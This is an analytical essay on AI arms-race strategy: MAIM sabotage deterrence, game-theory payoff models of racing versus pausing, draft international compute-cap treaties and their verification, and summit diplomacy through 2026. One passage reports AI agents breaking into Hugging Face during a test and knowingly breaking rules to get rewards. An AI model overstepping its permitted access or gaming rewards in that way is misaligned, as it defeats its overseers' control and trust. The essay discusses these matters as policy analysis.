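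By September 2026 Amodei was arguing for a more cautious approach than he had in 2024. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slowing the most advanced AI development while democracies kept their lead over China. These aims conflict because a slowdown uses up part of the lead. If American companies were nine months ahead, they could spend six extra months on safety and still be in front, but a delay of a year would need a matching delay in China. The American companies would also have to slow down together, or the cautious ones would lose customers to the rest. Trump played down the calls for a slowdown.

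Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, develop ways to counter hostile military AI, and keep as many options open as possible, rather than race to win or try to restrict the pace. A country that can survive coming second has less reason to take risks to come first. However, resilience against a foreign army would help little if anyone, anywhere, lost control of a superintelligence.

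### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research organization Center for AI Safety, wrote "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue from national security but reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They say satellites could easily find the site, many of the best researchers would be Chinese citizens, and China would not wait quietly for the United States to dominate it or lose control of the technology. They also reject leaving developers unrestricted, because terrorists could use the results. A voluntary moratorium seems hopeless to them because armies want the abilities that would trigger it.

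They expect rivals to restrain one another by threatening sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that made a bid for AI dominance would have to assume that its rivals would disable the project before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

- spying on developers' messages, phones and buildings;
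- secretly degrading a training run, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often;
- openly attacking data centres and their power supplies with computer code;
- bombing data centres or power plants;
- threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the attacker would have the advantage. Data centres above ground cannot be defended against hypersonic missiles, and building them underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. An insider or a hacker could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences, and to build them far from cities. They also want inspections, so that a rival could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary online service.

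MAIM is meant to gain time. The threat of sabotage would delay superintelligence and give both sides a reason to accept inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They claim that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, but this is hard to check because covert sabotage works best when the victim mistakes it for an accidental fault.

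In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that MAIM differs from racing because it would slow both sides, but they worry about escalation. If developers learned to withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another to stop work that looked harmless. But they allow that leaders who thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might take the risk, as Kennedy did over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

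The nuclear comparison is weakest on timing. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, which everyone can agree has happened. Sabotage has to come before a rival's AI project succeeds, so a government must guess what the project will become and when it will be dangerous. A government that waits for better evidence may wait too long, so each side has a reason to act early. Sabotage can also make it harder to see what a rival is doing. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, inspectors could no longer say where its most highly enriched uranium was.

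### How a race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the case for racing but argue that those assumptions make a race too dangerous. If superintelligence would overpower any army, and governments know it, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack it before it was finished, because a cyberattack or a conventional strike could seem less risky than waiting.

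The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals failed to understand superintelligence, could not see the project, or expected to win themselves. Rivals who did not understand superintelligence would not be racing. Secrecy would be difficult because the project would need enormous amounts of power, construction and staff. Rivals who expected to win would have to be close behind, so the United States would no longer have the lead that was supposed to allow time for safety work. Rivals could also catch up by stealing the results, and they would have more reason to attack if spying failed.

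The same assumptions imply that losing control of the AI would be both more likely and more harmful. A system that could defeat every army could also defeat its owner's army, and a jump in capabilities sudden enough to make a lead decisive would leave very little time to develop controls. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman think a successful American project would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend.

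Katzke and Futerman's argument works best against people who hold the strong assumptions. If AI instead brings large but gradual military advantages, as a more moderate advocate can argue, the danger of attack and the danger of sudden loss of control both shrink. But the harm from coming second also shrinks, which makes it harder to justify taking large risks to come first. Katzke and Futerman do not object to a country seeking a general technological lead without pursuing superintelligence.

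They also dispute the common comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. They think superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expected the other to do so, and would race only out of fear that the other was racing. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing (their table prints those two figures in the wrong order). A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Checks on compliance would therefore not have to be perfect, but that conclusion depends entirely on mutual restraint being worth so much more than the other outcomes.

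In another of their examples, a government gambles with human survival for national reasons. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It also believes that if it refrains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If American leaders consider those outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead, because 10 per cent is less than 20.

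Someone concerned only with human extinction would choose differently. If the Chinese project also had a 10 per cent chance of losing control, American restraint would cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 2. Restraint would be safer unless a Chinese project had more than a 50 per cent chance of losing control. But someone who thought Chinese dominance would permanently ruin humanity's prospects would side with the American leaders. The global framing can therefore support the race, but only on a very pessimistic view of a Chinese victory.

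According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Compton, a physicist who helped lead the Manhattan Project, accepted far lower odds than those. He set the acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million.

### Falling behind, going to war or losing control

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race. The first is that the United States might lose, since at most one side can win. An advocate of racing would answer that a country that refuses to compete is even more likely to fall behind. The risk of losing is a stronger objection if China is not yet trying to win, because an American race might persuade it to start.

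A race could also lead to war. It would speed up the automation of armies and might lead a weaker nuclear state to let AI control its launches, which the Soviet "dead hand" system came close to automating. AI power is also hard to measure. In the Cold War each side could count the other's silos, but two governments can reach very different conclusions about whose AI is better, and both may think they would win a war. Taiwan, where companies make a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a miscalculation. In the RAND collection, however, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could increase stability, because better information might reduce the misjudgements that lead to war.

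Unlike earlier arms races, an AI race carries the danger of losing control of the technology. Unsafe systems are quicker to build than safe ones, so a race takes time and money away from safety research. It also discourages the openness that would let outsiders notice problems, and it leaves the decision to build to whoever is least careful. If ten developers judge separately whether a system is safe to build, one overconfident developer can cause a disaster. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

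They also cite the investigations of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get rewards. The incident shows that developers do not fully control their present systems, but researchers still disagree about whether anyone would lose control of a superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues want the United States to do more safety research and share the results, even without a treaty. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because Americans were safer if Soviet bombs were secure. The same reasoning applies to methods of controlling AI. A country that fears both its rival and an accident in its rival's laboratory has a national interest in sharing these methods, provided they do not also help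 to make AI more powerful.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues say that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see little sign in public that Beijing is trying to get there first, and neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". American AI companies have a motive to promote it, since fear of China helps them argue against regulation. In the late 1950s, American politicians similarly warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that turned out not to exist.

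Some evidence points the other way. In autumn 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used Wu's plan to argue against a ban on superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

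A company's plan is not a national programme, but companies lead the American effort too. If Alibaba's investment does not show that China is racing, Meta's and OpenAI's plans alone cannot show that the United States is. The clearest difference between the two countries is that the US government openly talks about winning. Public statements are weak evidence of secret plans, however. Stalin told a journalist that he favoured strict control of atomic energy while his own scientists were working on a bomb. The claim that China is not racing is therefore plausible but unproven, and American policy has to allow for the possibility that it is wrong. Safety research makes sense in either case, but racing to beat a rival who is not racing could be a very serious mistake.

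### Models of the race

Economists and philosophers have used game theory to work out when rivals would choose to race. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model in which several teams compete to build powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking less care. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes how they measured "enmity" on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely, because teams that know they are close take less care.

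According to Roussel and colleagues, the later RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) also includes the profits that states make along the way and their beliefs about costs and timing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, adds existential risks that build up during the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

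Roussel and colleagues offer one of the simplest versions, in a preprint of May 2026. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Five quantities determine the result:

- The *capability gap* is how far the leader is ahead. Equal rivals have a gap of 0.
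- The *winner's advantage* runs from 0, where the loser does just as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The *cost of catastrophe* is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, which both states suffer. The unit is the value of winning safely, so a cost of 5 means a harm five times as large as the prize.
- *Uncertainty* measures how loosely the gap predicts the winner.
- *Safety* is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, which leaves a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

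The 15 per cent figure is a judgement based on surveys. In one survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, although median estimates for extinction itself are often about 5 per cent.

If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is *1 / (1 + e^(−gap ÷ uncertainty))*, which is 50 per cent for equal rivals. A state that races while its rival pauses gains an advantage equal to a lead of 0.15. With uncertainty at 0.1, this raises its chance of winning against an equal rival from 50 to about 82 per cent.

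Suppose also that the winner takes everything. The formulas then give equal rivals the following average payoffs.

| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | You race, rival pauses | You pause, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

If the cost is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would prefer a joint pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is 5, a state should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. If the cost is 10, pausing is slightly better even if the rival races.

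The points at which the choices change follow from two formulas:

*pause if the rival pauses: cost > winner's advantage × (1 − e^(−B)) × rival's chance ÷ (1 − safety) − 1*

*pause even if the rival races: cost > safety × winner's advantage × (e^B − 1) × rival's chance ÷ (1 − safety) − 1*

Here *B* is (1 − safety) ÷ uncertainty, which is 1.5 in this example. Safety is 0.85, the value for a racing state, and the rival's chance is its chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. For equal rivals, the formulas give thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9. With a lead of 0.3, the leader would win about 95 per cent of the time if both sides made the same choice, and the thresholds differ for each side. Roussel and colleagues name the four possible results.

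| Outcome | What the states do | Equal rivals | Leader ahead by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Cost below 1.6 | Does not occur |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | Cost from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | Cost below 3.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Cost above 8.9 | Cost above 3.9 |

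The leader can pause because it would still win about 82 per cent of the time against a laggard that raced. The laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 5 to 18 per cent. The risk of catastrophe is then only about 3 per cent, since the laggard must win and then lose control. If two equal rivals race, the risk is the full 15 per cent. In the model, a large lead therefore makes the world safer, which supports Aschenbrenner and Amodei. But the model takes the lead as given and leaves out any risks a state took to build it. A lead of 0.3 is about the smallest at which the leader would pause however low the cost.

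A pause is easier when rivals are less hostile. If the loser of the race kept 30 per cent of the prize, the thresholds for equal rivals would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. If the winner still took everything but the uncertainty doubled to 0.2, the thresholds would fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing would do less to secure victory. Roussel and colleagues interpret uncertainty partly as doubt that anyone can build superintelligence at all. This interpretation does not quite match their formulas, in which one of the two states always wins.

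They do not discuss what the formulas imply for someone who does not care which state wins. For such a person the winner's advantage is zero, so every threshold falls to −1. Since a catastrophe cannot have a negative cost, pausing is always best. In this model, all the reasons to race come from caring who wins. Someone who thinks an American victory would be better for all of humanity would put the winner's advantage above zero, and may then support racing for humanity's sake. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is largely about how much better an American victory would be.

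### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is the harm from delay. When both states pause in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk and no lost time. A real pause would postpone any benefits of superintelligence, including medicines for people who would die in the meantime. Suppose delay forfeits a fixed share of the prize. For someone indifferent to who wins, a joint pause beats a joint race if that share is less than *(1 − safety) × (1 + cost of catastrophe)*. If racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and catastrophe is as bad as the prize is good, the limit is 30 per cent of the prize. If a pause reduced the risk only to 10 per cent, the limit would be 10 per cent. With extinction at stake, most people would accept a long delay if they believed it would help, so much depends on whether safety researchers would use the time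 well.

The risk of a pause also depends on how long it lasts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of having a powerful one in use, which accumulates each month. At 1 per cent a month, the danger from use reaches about 11 per cent in a year and 15 per cent after about 16 months. In the paper's analysis, a pause stops the risky training while safety research continues and makes the models already in use less dangerous. A short pause at the right moment could therefore help a great deal, but a long one might not if people kept using dangerous systems.

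Another disputed assumption is how much one state's restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals race however large the catastrophe might be, because a danger that hits both sides equally, whoever goes first, does not affect a state's choice between going first and going second. Roussel and colleagues get a different result because in their model a state that pauses alone might still win safely. Yet pausing against an equal rival that raced would cut the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 per cent. If one country's restraint did not reduce the risk, fear of catastrophe would not be enough to make it stop.

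Real governments could also continue more carefully instead of racing or pausing, and they can change their minds as evidence comes in. Other countries might join the race, and a state that came second might later build its own superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that a government facing an election may have reasons to act against its country's long-term interest.

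Leaders also act on what they believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is growing, and cite scientists' warnings, polls and government action since 2023. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. But in January 2025 Trump revoked one of the government actions they cite, Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

If both governments accepted the model's 15 per cent risk and thought human extinction at least ten times as bad as victory was good, each would already have a reason to pause alone. Neither has paused. Their leaders may think the danger is much smaller, value victory much more, or doubt that a pause would make anyone safer, and an agreement that addressed only one of these reasons might not be enough.

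## Proposed international agreements to limit advanced AI

Neither the United States nor China has paused advanced AI development alone, so several researchers have drafted agreements under which both would stop together. The drafts mostly limit computing power, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips, and chips are easier to find and count than research ideas.

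Tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. A staff letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", called for a slowdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes in much more detail how a ban could work in practice, including the text of fifteen articles. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit known for arguing that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone.

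Earlier papers left more questions unresolved. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of computing power, but left the question of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) still listed what powers an agency would have, how nations would share control, and how violators would be treated as questions for future work.

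Countries could also develop advanced AI together in a joint project and forbid its development elsewhere, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have monopolized dangerous nuclear work. Finke (2026) writes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a single project could balance progress against safety better than competing companies do. But it would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and might become powerful relative to any single member. Scher and colleagues do not want a joint project yet because they think nobody, including an international body, knows how to make superintelligence safe.

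### Who would join and who would decide

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues starts with the United States and China. They estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

The two governments would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. A technical body would run the system day to day, and either government could veto its decisions. Other states would have a strong reason to join, since only members could buy large quantities of AI chips or the machines that make them. Taiwan could let inspectors into its chip factories without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

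Ordinary members would have little say. An amendment would take effect once the Council agreed to it, so the United States and China could together rewrite every member's obligations. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gives five states special rights, lets all its parties vote on amendments. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council because it could act quickly and because no agreement would work without those two countries. Their proposal allows for more Council members, but the founders would choose them.

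### What the draft would ban

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The chip limit uses the H100, a common Nvidia chip, as its unit.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ operations | Ban |
| Any other training | Above 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
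| Small-scale training | Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Keeping chips together | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

These limits are below the amount of computation companies already use to train models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so training it again would be illegal. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the main limit. People could keep using them, partly because the weights of many are public and nobody could recall them. The technical body could also make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses that it judged safe.

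Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip limit would affect few private owners. They would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, which is why the draft can exempt small clusters.

Under the draft, anyone who trains a model beyond these limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The Acheson-Lilienthal report would have treated unlicensed uranium mines the same way.

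### Counting the chips

Members would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay in place under private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Each government would submit a register with locations and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

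New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. China is building its own supply chain, which inspectors would have to monitor separately.

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. On their assumptions about speed, 1,000 H100s would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, and 100 would need about four months. The draft agreement therefore forbids some training that a government could do in a building that might go unnoticed. Sales records, power bills and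 informers would help, but mostly in finding private owners whose government wanted to catch them.

### Checking what the chips have done

Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper largely from RAND, divide the problem into four questions:

1. Did the operator really do the work it declared?
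2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did the declared chips do anything else?
4. Are there chips that nobody declared?

A government that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever question inspectors answered worst, so answering the other three well would add little. Scher and colleagues' own scheme draws on this work and on a 2025 Oxford report by Ben Harack and others.

Inspectors could check an operator's declaration by rerunning part of the declared job, with the operator's code and data, on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the declaration is probably accurate.

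Answering the second question requires testing a company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest using a hardware feature called Confidential Computing. The company and the inspectors first read and approve a testing program. The company then supplies its model in encrypted form, the inspectors supply their tests, and the chip releases only a small result, such as a pass or a fail. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried some versions of this in a pilot with Anthropic. If it worked between rivals, it would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy that helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

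To detect undeclared computation, inspectors would use power meters to estimate roughly how hard the chips had worked, then compare that total with the declared jobs. As in plutonium accounting, a small percentage error at a large facility can hide a significant amount. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could do about 26 × 10²⁴ operations in a month. If the meters were wrong by 5 per cent, the operator could hide 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than the draft agreement allows for any model.

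Accounts would therefore need other support. One option, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses in depth, is to limit how fast chips can exchange data. With the methods of 2025, training a model required far faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow finished models to run.

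### What nobody has built yet

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be used to answer all four questions. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

The technical layers are not ready, because engineers still have to design tamper-proof enclosures and suitable sensors, and work out how to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. Until they make substantial progress, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around these layers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to report reliably on themselves would take two to five years. In the meantime, inspectors would have to stay on site, and operators would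 have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not monitor well enough.

The other layers could start almost immediately, but nobody knows how well they would work. That depends on how many people a secret project would need and how loyal they would be.

The two proposals also differ in the size of the projects they cover. Baker and colleagues wrote about projects that use thousands of chips for months, because checking smaller ones would be more intrusive and need finer measurements, but the draft agreement's limits begin at 16 chips. Even if every method in the RAND paper worked, inspectors would have no proven way to enforce the lower part of the draft's range.

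A government could fund research on verification before deciding whether to sign an agreement. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that an American project to build advanced AI include a verification programme, with a contract for Nvidia, so that the United States could later switch to an agreed delay.

### Why a cap on computing power weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations a year from now would match one of 3 × 10²⁴ today, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Five years from now, it would match one of 2.4 × 10²⁶ today.

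The technical body could lower the limits as algorithms improve, but not for long. To hold the permitted capability steady, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and two after the next. After three years it would be below one, and inspectors would be looking for single chips. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. Progress can also be sudden. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

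A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better general training methods, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. Each state would punish violations, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

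They dislike the ban on research in their plan but consider it unavoidable. It would also be the hardest part for inspectors to check. They concede that a few researchers with common hardware might develop a different approach to AI unnoticed. Enforcing the ban would require judgements about the purpose of research, of the kind that made the Biological Weapons Convention so hard to police.

Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to hold AI below a fixed level indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced systems so that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities spread. Scher and colleagues object that some attacks, possibly including those using engineered germs, may have no adequate defence. But if the estimate of yearly progress is roughly right, a cap without a research ban gains a few years at most, and its value depends on how people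 use them.

### How an agreement would end

Most advocates of a halt to AI development want it to end once AI is safe enough. Finke examined nine earlier agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, START I and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover how a state may leave early.

Conditions for lifting limits on AI are hard to write. A good condition would track the real danger, make it clear whether the parties had met it, and hold up against companies with money at stake. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on every question within five days. Governments that had relied on the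 first result would have lifted their limits too soon. An accident-free record would also prove little, because it would come from the weaker systems that the agreement allowed.

Finke recommends limiting advanced AI for five years while a new organization proposes conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. The proposal is modeled on the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed states to study the ozone layer before the Montreal Protocol set limits, but the AI agreement would start with limits.

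The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues has no end date. They suggest lifting it after years of success in making AI systems reliably do what people intend, but the Council would have to agree. Either the United States or China could prolong the halt by refusing to change it. Finke's plan would let a state that wanted to resume the race block new conditions and refuse an extension.

Finke would also let a state leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement obtaining enough chips to rival the members and starting to build a data centre. He cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which put the fastest completed build of a leading data centre at about four months. The fastest planned build of a site that draws a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, is 12 months.

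If a member notices the construction after three months and gives notice at once, it is free to act after seven months. That is five months before a 12-month project would finish, but three months after a four-month project would. A four-month notice period is therefore long enough for the fastest projects only if members spot them on the first day. Being late might not matter much, since members would already have data centres and the outsider would still have to train a model. But Finke assumes a cap near the size of today's largest training runs. Under the much lower cap of Scher and colleagues, an outsider would need only about a thousand chips and far less construction.

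Short notice is more dangerous when the departing state wants to race. It could prepare while still a member, as North Korea did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the others would have four months to react. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. A great power might refuse to sign on those terms, or sign and later ignore them. Finke warns that states are more likely to cheat if an agreement leaves them no acceptable way out. He would drop the right to leave altogether if no country outside the agreement could build advanced AI, so the appropriate length of notice depends largely on which countries have stayed out.

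### Secret projects and the use of force

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, members would first respond to a state trying to build superintelligence with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If those failed, or in an emergency, any member could take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

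Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that openly provides for the use of force against violators. They argue that most such agreements leave force implicit, and that stating it openly deters violators and discourages abuse. Enforcement would resemble the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect between rivals, but with inspectors to supply evidence and rules about when to stop. The argument is reasonable for members, but a country that never joined has promised nothing, and if it had nuclear weapons it might respond to a strike on its data centres by going to war.

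Another weakness is that the Council decides by consensus. A surprise inspection would need its approval, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Either could also block a finding that its own attack on another country was unjustified. A veto would give a violator only limited protection, because the other country could take it as a sign of guilt and act without the Council. Enforcement between the two countries would then depend on the threat of retaliation, as it did under older arms treaties.

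Fear of secret AI projects could undo the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues even if nobody cheated. They accept that leaders might one day weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. To reduce that fear, the agreement would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Whistleblowers could come forward too late, however. The first director to defect from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, did so fourteen years after the ban on biological weapons took effect, and a secret AI project might need only a fraction of that time.

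### The price of a long halt

The draft would give governments new powers over data centres and researchers, and Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse them. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. This argument is persuasive for readers who expect superintelligence soon. Those who think it distant, or impossible with present methods, would be accepting guaranteed surveillance to prevent an unlikely tyranny. Narrow powers and joint control by several countries would help both groups, though a Council of two countries would do little to restrain either member at home.

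A halt would also delay whatever good more capable AI could do. The draft would let people keep using existing models and develop specialized ones, which would preserve some of the benefit, but Scher and colleagues expect that the halt could last for decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but still be too short, because nobody knows how long the safety research would take. Some researchers hope AI will speed up this research enough to make a short pause sufficient. Scher and colleagues respond that AI weak enough to be safe may be too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger AI brings back the danger.

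Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept the whole agreement at once, so they outline gradual steps towards it. The United States and China would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on vital systems such as power grids and hospitals. They would then exchange confidential reports and warn each other of large training runs, and only later turn to caps and inspections. Arms control has often developed this way, but here each year of preparation makes the final step harder, because chips spread, training gets cheaper, and companies release more capable models that the agreement would allow people to keep. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Once models can do that, inspectors would have to check how people use them as well as how companies train new ones, and Scher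 and colleagues are unsure how difficult that would be.

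## What governments have agreed about AI by December 2026

Governments have agreed to far less than these drafts would require. By early December 2026 they had signed several declarations and created two United Nations bodies that can only advise. The United States and China had also opened a dialogue and promised to tell each other about AI incidents. None of these agreements limits how capable AI systems may be.

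### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to keep studying the danger and to meet again.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. No other summit has come closer to a promise to stop, but each company chose its own limits and faced no penalty for ignoring them.

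Later summits dealt more with investment and access to the technology. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries including China signed a statement on inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain declined. The United States and China both signed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but its commitments were voluntary.

Two legal texts impose binding obligations. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires states that ratify it to protect human rights and democracy when they use AI, but it does not cover national defence. The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to companies. Since August 2025 it has required developers who offer the largest models in Europe to assess severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Companies usually sell the same models everywhere, so people outside Europe get some of the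 protection. But the Act exempts military systems and does little about models that companies keep for their own use.

### The United Nations and China's proposals

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. The panel's 40 members summarize research for governments but do not recommend policy. When the Assembly approved the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. The Assembly scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Scientific assessments helped governments tighten the ozone treaty, and the AI panel could do similar work if governments agreed on a comparable treaty for AI.

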